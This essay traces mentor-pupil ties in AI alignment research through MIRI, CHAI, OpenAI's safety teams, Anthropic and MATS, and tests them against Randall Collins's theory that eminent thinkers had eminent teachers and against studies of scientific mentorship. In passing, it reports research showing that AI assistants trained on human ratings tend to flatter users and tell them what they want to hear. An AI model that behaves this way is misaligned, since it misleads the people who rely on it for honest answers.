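# Master-disciple lineages and intellectual inheritance in AI alignment research

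## Alignment research groups and the kinds of tie between mentor and pupil

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims that their designers and users intend. Modern systems can fail to do so because of how they are built. Engineers train a neural network on examples, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and then reward it for answers that people rate highly. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, wanted or not, so an assistant rewarded for pleasing answers may end up flattering people. Alignment researchers try to detect and close such gaps between intended and actual behaviour, including in future systems more capable than the people who check them.

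Many of these researchers learned the work from a particular person. The sociologist Randall Collins has argued that eminent thinkers usually had eminent teachers, and a small field with a few well-known figures is a natural place to look for the same pattern. Here, a mentor is someone who guides another person's research over months or years, and a pupil is the person guided. A lineage is a chain of such ties over two or more generations.

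The field has had little time to form long chains of mentors and pupils. Its oldest organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says it turned to the problem between 2000 and 2003, more than a decade before the word "alignment" came into use. The number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that urges people to enter the field. That count includes policy staff and organisers as well as researchers. Even on a generous reading of "a few dozen", about nine in ten of the people in the field in 2025 had joined since 2017.

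Doctoral training is also slow. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2013 to 2020, and was due to start as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in July 2021, according to *Our People*, the staff page of CHAI, the Berkeley centre where he studied. A student who joined him that autumn and took as long as he did would finish in 2028. New generations form faster outside the universities. Nina Panickssery was a trainee in the summer of 2023 and has since mentored several groups of trainees, according to *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the home page of MATS, the fellowship that trained her. But a chain that begins with MIRI's founders, or with the first professors who took up the subject in the 2010s, has had time for only two or three generations.

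### The groups

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but changed direction when Yudkowsky concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a separate problem. From 2013 to 2018 its staff worked on foundational mathematics and ran workshops for researchers from other backgrounds. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this research would succeed in time, and MIRI now works mainly to persuade the public and governments to stop AI development.

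The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy funded the launch with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, which it explained in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) partly as a way to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Conn (2016) described the plan as training AI systems to understand what a person really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and his advisers showed that a robot able to disable its own off-switch is more likely to let a person turn it off if it is uncertain how much the possible outcomes are worth.

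OpenAI has had a succession of safety teams. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on safety there in its early years and later left. In 2023 the company set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the alignment problem before dangerously capable systems arrived, and publicly promised it 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, according to a critical commentary in Lawfare. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later as both leaders left, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2024). In September 2024 it created a "mission alignment" team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's mission rather than do alignment research. OpenAI broke up that team in early 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

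OpenAI's safety systems team lasted longer, and its leadership passed from Lilian Weng to Johannes Heidecke in 2024. When Heidecke's departure became public in July 2026, OpenAI made Saachi Jain interim head and put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president who also runs research. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such merger in under two years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports the Financial Times' account that in July OpenAI disbanded another team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, and the company's reply that the team remains. Few of OpenAI's teams lasted long enough to train anyone from start to finish, so a lineage there has to be traced through named people.

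Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. One of the founders, Chris Olah, built up its interpretability team. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained neural network's internal parts to find out what computations it performs.

Among university groups, CHAI has the fullest public record of who taught whom. Other groups that recur in alignment researchers' careers are the Alignment Research Group, which Samuel Bowman started at New York University; David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University, which studies the inner workings of neural networks; and Mila in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio founded Mila in 1993, before anyone used the word "alignment" in this sense, and most of its researchers work on other questions.

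MATS, originally short for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors. It began in late 2021 as a part-time project run by Stanford students, and MATS names Ryan Kidd, now its chief executive, among its co-founders. The researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor in the trial round. The announcement *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) lists six mentors for that summer. The main programme lasts about three months, though MATS set the autumn 2026 round at ten weeks. Fellows can apply to stay for a further six to twelve months.

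### Doctoral, working and fellowship ties

A doctoral tie is mentorship through a PhD. Hadfield-Menell had three advisers at Berkeley (Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell), so a family tree with one parent per person would misdescribe him. Doctoral ties last for years and are publicly recorded, since a thesis names its supervisors. But the dates of a PhD can overstate how long a student worked on alignment. Rohin Shah began his six-year Berkeley PhD in 2014 working on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and joined CHAI only in his fourth year, after he became convinced that safe AI mattered.

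A working tie is mentorship through a shared team or job, such as a manager teaching a new employee how to do research or a professor guiding a postdoctoral researcher. Karthika Mohan took her PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles, under Judea Pearl, known for his work on causal reasoning. She was then a postdoc at CHAI from 2017 to 2021, with Russell as her mentor. A family tree based on theses would place her under Pearl and omit her tie to Russell, which was formed at an alignment centre.

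A fellowship tie is mentorship through a training programme of a few months. Johannes Treutlein spent the summer of 2022 at MATS under Hubinger, who was then a research fellow at MIRI. Treutlein credits the programme with matching them and says he would otherwise have found it harder to join Hubinger's projects. They later wrote a paper together. Ten or twelve weeks is barely long enough to count as mentorship, so an extension matters. A pupil who stays on for another year has had about as much research time as many postdocs get.

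One person can have several kinds of tie. Treutlein went on to a PhD at CHAI, and since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic, where Hubinger also works. Their shared employer does not establish that their fellowship tie became a working tie.

### What counts as evidence of a tie

A tie between mentor and pupil counts if a thesis record, a CV, an institution's page or a person's own account indicates that one person guided the other. Evidence only that two people worked together is not enough, because it doesn't show which of them taught the other, if either did.

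Co-authorship alone does not count as a tie between mentor and pupil. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which MATS features among its fellows' work, found that five leading AI assistants consistently tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The paper has nineteen authors, and MATS credits it to one fellow, Meg Tong. Some of the nineteen were surely mentor and pupil, but the author list doesn't show which. Treutlein's paper with Hubinger counts only because MATS separately states that Hubinger was his mentor.

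Sharing an employer proves even less. Tomek Korbak, one of the nineteen, later worked on safety at OpenAI alongside Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026, describe how they got there. Korbak wrote a PhD on training language models by reinforcement and then worked at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang had been an OpenAI policy intern in 2019 and led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned. Balesni helped to start Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misaligned AI. All three took part in a joint position paper before they were colleagues at OpenAI. They had an employer and a publication in common, and nothing in these careers makes any of them the pupil of another. (The letter followed their dismissal. OpenAI accuses them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, as Financial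 Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports; the three maintain that they kept to the working norms of the time.)

Taking over someone's post is no better as evidence of having been their pupil. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) names Weng, Heidecke and Jain as successive heads of safety systems. Heidecke may have learned a great deal from Weng, but the order in which they held the post does not show it.

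Reading is the hardest tie to exclude from mentorship, because it does shape people. Steven Wang, a research engineer at CHAI from 2018 to 2021, became interested in AI safety after reading the 80,000 Hours career guide. The guide may have changed his career, but its writers never read his drafts or told him that an experiment was not worth running. Dragan, Jaime Fisac and Hadfield-Menell all did research with him at Berkeley, so a search for his mentors should start with them. Counting readers as pupils would also make the category too broad. Yudkowsky's blog posts of 2006 to 2012 led to the community blog LessWrong, where much early discussion of alignment took place. If reading him were enough, a large part of the field would count as his pupils, and there would be little point in asking who had an eminent mentor.

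This rule favours ties to eminent mentors because they are easier to document. People name a famous mentor in their biography and are apt to leave out an obscure one, and a programme that wants applicants will advertise its best-known names. A simple count would therefore exaggerate how often researchers have eminent mentors, especially for the researchers with the longest biographies. The rule also misses guidance that nobody wrote down, such as whatever passed between senior and junior participants at MIRI's workshops.

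### What doctoral records leave out

Scholars who study academic descent often work from genealogies of doctorates. The best known, the Mathematics Genealogy Project, links each person to a university, a thesis and an adviser. These genealogies suit fields where nearly everyone has a PhD in the subject they practise, which is not the case in alignment research.

Some prominent people in the field have no doctorate. Yudkowsky, who founded the oldest group, has no degree, so a doctoral genealogy could not include him. Joseph Bloom is Head of Model Transparency at the AI Security Institute. MATS lists his training as a double degree in computational biology and statistics, followed by a fellowship under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. A register of theses would not include his tie to Nanda. MATS admits people from economics, physics, biology and public health, and takes founders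 and organisers with no research background. Its published biographies are advertisements, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of the field lacks a PhD, but they do show that researchers can reach senior posts without one.

Others took their doctorates in a different subject. Kidd's is in physics, from the University of Queensland. Andrew Critch's is in mathematics, from Berkeley, on applications of algebraic geometry to machine learning models. He has been a research fellow at MIRI and a research scientist at CHAI. His doctoral ancestors are mathematicians who may well have taught him how to prove things, but tracing that lineage would not reveal his connection to MIRI.

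Tracing lineage only through theses also leaves out Russell's ties to postdocs such as Mohan. CHAI names him as mentor or supervisor of three more, Ben Plaut, Khanh Nguyen and Michael Cohen, who earned their PhDs under other people at Stanford, Maryland and Oxford respectively.

Doctoral records can also overcount a mentor's pupils in alignment research. Thanard Kurutach finished a Berkeley PhD under Abbeel and Russell with a thesis on learning, planning and acting with models, then went to work for Cruise, a maker of self-driving cars. A register of theses would list both him and Hadfield-Menell as Russell's pupils. Only their later work shows which of the two continued in alignment research.

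## The theory that eminent thinkers descend from eminent teachers

Randall Collins based his claim about eminent teachers on the history of philosophy. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), he maps who taught, befriended and opposed whom among the philosophers of ancient Greece, medieval Christendom, the Islamic world, modern Europe, China, India and Japan. He chose philosophy because its records go back furthest and because most specialised disciplines branched off from it, and he means the theory to apply to those disciplines too. The work took him 25 years. He told Zócalo Public Square, in *Mapping Big Thinkers and Their Ideas*, that the regional experts he met usually had little interest in networks but helped him find the important literature.

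Collins thinks that the history of philosophy is largely the history of groups, by which he means friends, discussion partners and close circles that often resemble social movements. In his view, ideas take shape in the arguments within and between these groups. Politics and economics matter mainly because they determine which schools, monasteries and universities can support thinkers. He rejects the common approach among historians of ideas of tracing how one argument leads to another as though the people who held them hardly mattered, and he also rejects popular accounts that credit the lone genius.

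### How Collins scored eminence and counted ties

Collins ranked philosophers by the number of pages that standard histories of philosophy give them. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1999, noted that these histories included detailed scholarly works such as the Cambridge histories. Collins classed 136 philosophers as major, 366 as secondary and 2,152 as minor.

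Quinton found most of the rankings reasonable, but he would have replaced Herbert Spencer with G. E. Moore. Spencer is one of only four English-speaking philosophers active between 1850 and 1950 who rank as major, and Quinton describes him as popular for a while but never taken seriously by experts. Anaximander also ranks as major, on the basis of one surviving sentence, and Quinton suspected that Collins had promoted some obscure Greeks to support his claim that every generation has two stars.

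Collins then drew the ties between these people, generation by generation, in dozens of diagrams. Vertical ties join masters to pupils, and horizontal ties join contemporaries, whether allies or opponents. Classifying these ties takes judgement, and Collins sometimes got it wrong. He shows George Berkeley as a disciple of sorts to Isaac Newton, although Berkeley fiercely criticised Newton's calculus. Quinton thought such slips trivial in a work of this size.

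The major philosophers have the most ties. Perning and Bernhart (2012), in a student handout on Collins's second chapter, add that the top-ranked philosophers have many ties to both teachers and pupils. Collins concludes that more eminent philosophers are more tightly bound to chains of other eminent philosophers and to circles of contemporaries.

Totals of this kind are weak evidence about teachers in particular, because a philosopher with thirty pupils has many ties no matter who taught him. To test the claim about descent, we would have to compare the share of major philosophers who had an eminent master with the share of minor philosophers who did. The second share could easily be high too, because famous teachers attract many pupils, most of whom stay obscure.

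Collins's own wording is also looser than the idea that eminence descends from teacher to pupil. He writes that notable philosophers belong to chains of known teachers and students, to circles of significant contemporaries, or to both, so someone with an unknown teacher and brilliant friends would fit.

### What a pupil gains, and why the pupil leaves

Collins's explanation starts from the view that intellectual life happens chiefly in lectures, debates and discussions. He thinks that even solitary thinking is a conversation with an imagined audience, which *The sociology of philosophies: A précis* (2000), his summary of the book, calls "internalized" conversation. A pupil of a leading thinker therefore joins the conversation at its centre, which brings several advantages.

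The pupil first gains cultural capital, Collins's term for the ideas, techniques and open problems that a thinker can draw on. Much of it is available in books, but they contain far more than a beginner can absorb, and a master who is active in the current debate can steer a pupil towards the parts worth learning.

The pupil also gains emotional energy, the confidence and drive that come from intense contact with other thinkers. Here Collins borrows from the sociology of ritual, especially Erving Goffman's studies of the unspoken rules of everyday encounters. People who gather and fix their attention on the same thing come away with stronger feelings about it and about each other. A good seminar works this way, with truth as the object everyone treats as sacred.

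Energy and cultural capital tend to reinforce each other, since a confident person pushes into the middle of a debate and learns more there. But an ambitious student with nothing promising to work on gets frustrated and loses that ambition. Collins believes that this exchange depends on people meeting face to face, and that neither print nor email has changed that.

Close contact with a teacher shows the pupil which problems are still open. Collins argues that great doctrines need great imperfections, because a fully solved problem leaves successors with nothing to do. A newcomer must also learn to present ideas so that the people who matter will recognise them as contributions. Quinton points out that Ludwig Wittgenstein could ignore this etiquette and write his *Tractatus* in cryptic aphorisms because he already knew everyone important in Cambridge and had Bertrand Russell's patronage.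 Such patronage is a different advantage from being taught well.

The last step is to depart from the master. Collins thinks a community of thinkers can pay attention to only a few positions at once. By his count, three to six schools of thought normally survive for more than a generation or two, a pattern he calls the "law of small numbers". An argument needs at least two sides, and nobody can keep track of more than a handful of opponents.

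A pupil who repeats the master's position competes for a place that the master already holds. The ambitious pupil takes the master as a model of how to be a thinker, but uses the master's materials to build something that contradicts the master's conclusions. Collins adds that strong schools tend to split while weak ones merge, so most breaks should occur in flourishing schools.

### Kant, Fichte and the German idealists

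Collins (2007), in *Социология философий*, a Russian translation of parts of his book, opens with the example of German idealism. The movement's main works appeared over 38 years, not much more than one generation, from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1781 to Arthur Schopenhauer's *The World as Will and Representation* in 1819.

Kant supplied the idealists' ideas, but he was much older than they were and lived some way off in Königsberg. Johann Gottlieb Fichte was the only idealist to meet him, and he began his career with Kant's support. By Collins's account, Fichte then inspired the younger Schelling and Hegel while they were students at Tübingen, made Jena the centre of the new philosophy, joined the circle of Romantics around the Schlegel brothers in Dresden, and moved to Berlin, where he helped to found a new kind of university. Hegel later established his own school in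 Berlin, where Schopenhauer lectured in competition with him, without success.

The idealist movement shows the steps of the theory. Collins writes that it infected its recruits with creative energy and offered them promising tasks in newly opened lines of thought. Kant's successors also departed from him by building the kind of philosophy that his first *Critique* had ruled out. Kant himself turned towards idealism only late in life, when the movement already existed.

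The example is harder to read as a line of teachers and pupils. Collins describes personal contact and backing between Kant and Fichte, but not months or years of guidance. Fichte, Schelling and Hegel were close enough in age that they look more like peers than teachers and pupils, and Collins casts Fichte as the group's organiser. He considers this a typical role, separate from that of the intellectual leader, and thinks a group succeeds when it has both.

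Collins also mentions the chain from Alfred North Whitehead to Russell to Wittgenstein, which involved more actual teaching. Whitehead taught Russell mathematics at Cambridge and later wrote *Principia Mathematica* with him, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Russell taught Wittgenstein, who took up his teacher's problems about the nature of logic and came to reject many of his answers. As Quinton puts it, Wittgenstein both exploited and spurned Russell's patronage.

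### Four predictions

The theory would be of limited interest if it applied only to dead philosophers. Four predictions follow from it that researchers can check in other fields:

1. Eminent people have had eminent mentors more often than their less eminent peers have.
2. Personal contact with a mentor adds something that reading the mentor's work does not.
3. The most creative pupils break with their mentors.
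4. Isolated founders, who had neither notable teachers nor a circle of able contemporaries, are rare.

Testing the first prediction requires a comparison group. A list of famous people with famous mentors proves little if their unknown colleagues had the same mentors. Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether the mentors taught their pupils anything or merely chose able ones.

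The useful comparison for the second is between people who only studied the author's writings and people who studied the same writings and also worked with the author. If both groups did equally well, that would cast doubt on Collins's emphasis on face-to-face contact.

The third is easy to confirm by accident, because almost every researcher disagrees with a former teacher about something. A break therefore has to mean that the pupil rejected a central claim or method. The people who judge how creative the pupils were should not be the ones who decide which pupils broke away. Anyone testing the fourth has to define isolation beforehand. Otherwise they can always find a correspondent or a relative who helped, and count the founder as connected.

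### Objections and replies

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at Warwick, calls Collins the undisputed pioneer of the sociology of philosophy but distrusts his measure of eminence. In *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy* (2000), Fuller objects that Collins relies mainly on histories by twentieth-century professional philosophers, who applied their own firm views of what counted as philosophy to people who had never encountered those views. William Whewell, Pierre Duhem and Ernst Mach, who helped to found the philosophy of science, may not have recognised today's line between science and philosophy. Fuller suspects that thinkers who were "more than just philosophers", including many writers on ethics, politics and law, rank low for the same reason. He complains that Collins reproduced the profession's view of itself when he should have looked beneath it.

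Collins answers that no better standard exists. He argues that ideas are creative because they hold other people's interest, so it makes no sense to imagine equally creative thinkers whom everybody overlooked. He measures thinkers by how far their ideas spread across generations. Reputations can take a long time to settle, and Spinoza's rose a century after his death. Collins ends his survey around 1935 because he thinks it is too early to judge anyone later, a rule that would exclude every alignment researcher.

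This position is consistent, but it changes the theory from one about who thinks well to one about who is remembered. It also doesn't answer Fuller's complaint, since other historians would remember different people.

A second objection is that successful pupils make their masters famous. If so, eminent thinkers would appear to have had eminent teachers even if the teachers had contributed nothing. The best example comes from Collins himself, who says that Fichte made Kant what he became for the history of philosophy, though he explains that "Fichte" is shorthand for a social movement that took up Kant's ideas and carried them forward. Johann Gottfried Herder, who really was Kant's pupil, became famous before Kant did, but anyone who looked up the two men today would find a famous pupil with a famous teacher.

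In later work on modernist architects, Collins argues that prestige passes from pupils to masters as well as from masters to pupils, and that successful architects build a following that reflects well on them decades later. This better explains how people become famous, but it weakens the case that a master's eminence helps to make the pupil eminent.

Page counts can't separate the two effects, since historians give Kant space partly for what Fichte and Hegel did with his ideas. A fairer test would score mentors on what they had achieved when the pupil arrived and ignore what their pupils did later. I would put more weight on one small study designed this way than on a much larger set of retrospective rankings.

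Gaps in the surviving records also exaggerate the contrast Collins draws between major and minor philosophers. Historians know a great deal about Hegel's teachers but often nothing about a minor philosopher's, so minor figures look less connected than they were.

There is also a bias the other way. Some minor philosophers are known chiefly as somebody's pupil. Collins lists Anchipylus, Moschus and Plistenos, for example, as pupils of Phaedo, himself a pupil of Socrates. Obscure thinkers without a notable teacher were less likely to leave even a name. It is hard to say which bias is larger. Collins recognises the general difficulty and devotes an appendix to the incompleteness of the record.

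He also appeals to gaps in the evidence when he discusses isolates, the thinkers who seem to have worked alone. He argues that Gottlob Frege had more contacts than people suppose, and that the ninth-century philosopher Erigena may look solitary only because so little evidence survives from his time. The point about Erigena is fair, but missing evidence can't support the theory.

Quinton offers two harder cases, Bernard Bolzano in Prague and Giambattista Vico in Naples. He says that neither had anyone of his own stature to argue with and that both deserve to rank as major. Collins ranks them as secondary, so they don't count as exceptions among the major philosophers. Collins's scoring method makes this likely because it depends on how many pages later histories give a thinker, and a thinker with no followers to carry his ideas forward gets fewer. Quinton still concedes that significant exceptions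 are few, which he finds unsurprising because philosophy is difficult and usually takes a long apprenticeship.

The remaining objection is that Collins explains away philosophers and their ideas. Quinton compares the book to a vast and learned work on opera by a man deaf from birth. Philosophers do compete for attention, he says, but Russell and Moore attacked the idealism of their elders because they thought it was false. On Collins's account, it would not matter what they were arguing about. Rearranging inherited material also doesn't explain a real novelty such as Wittgenstein's argument that a purely private language is impossible.

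Particular people are hard to account for too. *Elias and the sociology of ideas* (2023), a critique of Collins, takes up the case of Søren Kierkegaard, who completed more than ten major works between 1843 and 1848 alongside thousands of pages of journals. It holds that the sociology of ideas should identify the specific social conditions behind such a thinker's development. Carrigan, in *Notes on the Social Life of Theory 1.2*, agrees with Collins that networks matter but doubts that anyone could explain the dealings between Whitehead, Russell and Wittgenstein while ignoring what the three men were like. (Carrigan was responding to the opening of the book and says that he had yet to read the main analysis.)

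Collins replies that he does not deny that people choose, think or make efforts. "I deny only that analysis should stop here," he writes in a passage that Carrigan quotes. Willpower comes and goes, and he wants to know why. That seems a reasonable question, and emotional energy is at least a candidate answer. But Russell had other students at Cambridge, who could hear the same lectures and bring him the same problems. Their ties to him help explain why one of his pupils might write an important book on logic, but they explain much less about why that pupil was Wittgenstein.

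## What studies of mentors and pupils in science have measured

Modern scientists have left much fuller records than ancient philosophers did, and prizes and citation counts let researchers judge eminence without relying on historians. Since the 1970s, researchers have examined whether successful scientists had successful mentors. Most studies found that they did, but it is much harder to show that the mentors were the reason for their success.

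Many of the studies also measure something other than eminence. A major prize or a place among the most cited people in a field is a sign of eminence, but a long list of publications shows productivity, and a professor can train dozens of pupils without becoming well known. Research on ordinary mentoring is even less relevant, because it compares students who had a mentor with students who had none. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* reports that a review of 166 such studies found small benefits, including a correlation of 0.19 between mentoring and academic success.

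### Nobel laureates who worked under Nobel laureates

In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman followed the careers of American Nobel laureates who won between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. Of 92 laureates, 48 had worked as students or assistants under other laureates. Ten laureates had trained 30 of the 71 American laureates counted in *Social stratification in science* (2024), a British study that re-examines her argument.

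The laureates told Zuckerman that these mentors had shown them how a first-rate scientist works and what standard a result has to meet. The mentors had also helped them recognise big problems and encouraged them to take the risk of working on them. The laureates valued these lessons more than the facts and techniques they had learned. This is close to what Collins's theory predicts, but people looking back on their own success may give a famous teacher too much credit. The interviews also left out pupils of the same mentors who had achieved little.

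The figure of 48 out of 92 also lacks a comparison group. Many scientists who never won a prize may have had a laureate mentor too, since a few professors can supervise a large share of a field's students. Angrist and Diederichs (2025) found in *Dissertation Paths* that a minority of advisers did most of the advising at eight highly selective economics schools.

Some mentors had already won their prize when the future laureate joined them, while others won it years later. A student can seek out a known laureate, so a mentor's fame may attract people who would have done well elsewhere. That explanation works less well for mentors who had not yet won.

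The prize is an imperfect measure of eminence, because mentors can help their pupils win it. Zuckerman gives many examples of laureates who nominated former pupils and then lobbied for them, often strenuously. Such sponsorship, which also includes references, introductions and jobs, can make a pupil eminent without making the pupil a better scientist.

*Social stratification in science* sets out a criticism by the historian Elisabeth Crawford, who argues that little separates American laureates from other leading scientists except a series of decisions made in Sweden. Zuckerman agrees that many scientists without the prize were the equals of those who had it, but she thinks the wider processes that brought people before the committees still need explaining. Her view is reasonable, but it means that a count of laureates with laureate mentors partly measures who had a well-placed supporter.

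A later analysis in Nature placed 702 of 736 laureates in one connected academic family, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people*. Ordinary scientists belong to large families too, because genealogies join up quickly when each mentor has many pupils. The 7,259 mathematicians studied in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) all came from one connected genealogy, and few of them were famous.

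*Mentorship, memory, and honor* summarises a network study which found that laureates had significantly more laureates among their academic ancestors and descendants. This supports Collins's first prediction, that eminent people are more likely than their peers to have had eminent mentors, though laureate mentors may simply have been good at choosing pupils.

### Selection effects and the pupils of future prizewinners

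Zuckerman describes how eminent scientists look for outstanding students while ambitious students look for eminent scientists, a process she calls "bilateral associative selection". This produces a selection effect, in which the pupils of eminent mentors succeed because they were already talented, whatever the mentors taught them.

Selection starts long before anyone applies to a laboratory. Over half of Zuckerman's laureates had fathers who were scientists, science teachers, engineers or physicians. Such parents can tell a child which laboratories to aim for and may know the people who run them.

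*Social stratification in science* looked for similar advantages among 2,112 Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, born from 1900 onwards. About two-fifths of the Fellows who had won a Nobel Prize or a comparable international award came from higher professional families, compared with about a third of the others. This comparison does not test whether the prizewinners had better mentors, but it does show how family background could make a scientist more likely to both find a good mentor and win a prize, even before the scientist and mentor met.

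Many studies do not control for selection. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Advisor-advisee Relationship via Scholarly Data Analysis*, used an algorithm to infer from publication records who had advised whom in computer science. They ranked people by h-index. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Pupils of advisers in the top tenth were more likely to reach the top tenth themselves. The comparison controls for how long the advisers had been publishing, but not for how able the pupils were when they started. It also includes only people with at least five papers and at least ten years of publishing, so it omits anyone who left early.

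The selection effect can fully explain a correlation like this. Van Ours and Ridder, in *Fast Track or Failure*, studied economics PhD students at three Dutch universities and found that students with more productive supervisors were more likely to finish. This seemed to be because productive supervisors attracted and selected better students. Van Ours and Ridder found no evidence that having an active researcher as a supervisor helped in itself. Finishing a PhD is a much smaller achievement than winning a prize, but the same explanation could apply to prizes.

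Researchers often try to remove the selection effect by matching pupils who had an eminent mentor with pupils who didn't but were similar in other recorded ways, such as field, period and early publications. If the pupils with eminent mentors still do better, differences in those recorded traits can't be the reason.

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, and their 1,167,518 papers. They grouped mentors with similar records, including one in each group who would later win a prize, and compared the mentors' pupils. These pupils had trained before the prize was awarded, so its prestige could not have drawn them to the mentor.

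Pupils of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as the matched pupils to win a prize, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. Because these outcomes measure eminence, the study is one of the most direct tests of Collins's first prediction. Its statistical models explain 34 to 44 percent of the variation in pupils' success, but that figure includes every factor in the models, not only the mentor's contribution.

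Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to a hidden ability of the future prizewinners, a skill in producing and communicating celebrated research that their earlier records did not reveal. This may be right, but pupils can also have abilities that their records do not show. Two applicants may have the same degree and the same number of papers, while one asks much better questions at interview. A good scientist choosing between them will notice this difference, even though it is not recorded in a database. Matching removes only the part of the selection effect that comes from recorded differences, and the matched data cannot be used to tell how much is left.

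Ma and colleagues also found that the most successful pupils studied original topics and wrote no more than a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. This fits Collins's view that ambitious pupils must depart from their master's position, though a pupil can take a mentor's methods to a new topic without rejecting anything the mentor believed. It is also uncertain whether studying original topics made these pupils successful, since a pupil with plenty of ideas has less need to borrow a topic.

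### Studies that count a scientist's pupils

Several large studies measure a scientist's success by the number of pupils they train, because records of who trained whom are easier to obtain than agreement on who is eminent. Malmgren and colleagues did this with the Mathematics Genealogy Project, which then listed 114,666 mathematicians. They analysed the 7,259 who graduated between 1900 and 1960, because those records were the most reliable.

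More eminent mathematicians had trained more pupils. Members of the National Academy of Sciences had trained many more than other mathematicians, and mathematicians with more pupils had also published more. The study compared mentors with their pupils only by how many pupils each had, so it did not test whether Academy members had mentors who were also members.

Malmgren and colleagues shuffled the genealogy to find out how many pupils each person would have had if mentors made no difference. They swapped mentors among people who had graduated in the same year, leaving everyone's own number of pupils unchanged. In a stricter version, they swapped mentors only if the mentors had also graduated in the same year as each other, which preserved the age gap between mentor and pupil. They made 1,000 random genealogies of each kind and compared them with the real one.

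Mentors who trained ten or more pupils over their careers did better with the early ones. Pupils they taught in the first third of their careers went on to train 29 percent more pupils of their own than expected, and those they taught in the last third trained 31 percent fewer. Pupils of mentors who trained fewer than three went on to train 37 percent more than expected, regardless of when in the mentor's career they were taught.

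These figures do not support the simple claim that prolific mentors produce prolific pupils, since a mentor who knew how to train good teachers at 35 presumably still knew how at 65. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy mentors may give each pupil less time as their careers go on, or that students who hope to train many pupils themselves may seek out rising mathematicians and avoid those near retirement. Shuffling the genealogy shows that the pattern is unlikely to be chance, but it cannot separate these explanations because it does not account for differences in the pupils' initial ability.

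A doctoral genealogy also leaves out later mentors. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who had both a PhD mentor and a postdoctoral mentor. They measured whether each scientist went on to train anyone, which they took as a sign of having a lasting research post. Sixty percent of the scientists had trained nobody. They also measured how many people each scientist trained per decade.

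Pupils of prolific mentors were more likely to stay in academic research and trained others at a higher rate, and the postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the PhD mentor. For each additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, the pupil's odds of staying rose by 8.9 percent, and the pupil's own rate of training others rose by 2.6 percent. Pupils of older postdoctoral mentors also had better odds of staying, the reverse of what Malmgren and colleagues found for older mentors in mathematics. Liénard and colleagues suggest that the qualities of a good mentor may depend on the job market the pupil enters.

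Liénard and colleagues then asked whether it helps to learn different things from different mentors. They compared the words in the abstracts of each person's papers, leaving out papers that mentor and pupil had written together. Pupils were more likely to stay in research when their work resembled that of both mentors but the mentors' work was not much alike. Liénard and colleagues conclude that successful pupils combined ideas from two separate areas. These pupils might also have had more job opportunities, since two mentors in different areas know different people.

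Liénard and colleagues tested two ways that selection could explain the postdoctoral mentor's importance. Successful pupils might have moved from a less prolific mentor to a more prolific one, or into a thriving subfield. Accounting for either one did not improve the model's predictions. These checks are sensible, but a laboratory head choosing a postdoc can also read the candidate's thesis and call the PhD supervisor, and the data include neither the thesis nor the supervisor's opinion.

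*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) examined over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related areas of physics and chemistry. Having several PhD supervisors helped a student to train more people later. When the supervisors had very different expertise, students became more likely to train many pupils but also more likely to train none. An average would hide this, because one outcome raises it and the other lowers it.

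Different mentors may also provide different kinds of help. Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026), in *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, studied holders of career development awards from the US National Institutes of Health. The award holders associated their research mentors with publications and grants, but more often associated career benefits and personal support with other people who coached them, sponsored them or introduced them to contacts. They reported these benefits themselves, and all of them had already won a competitive award, so the study cannot show whether successful applicants had different kinds of mentor from unsuccessful ones.

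### Large and small research groups

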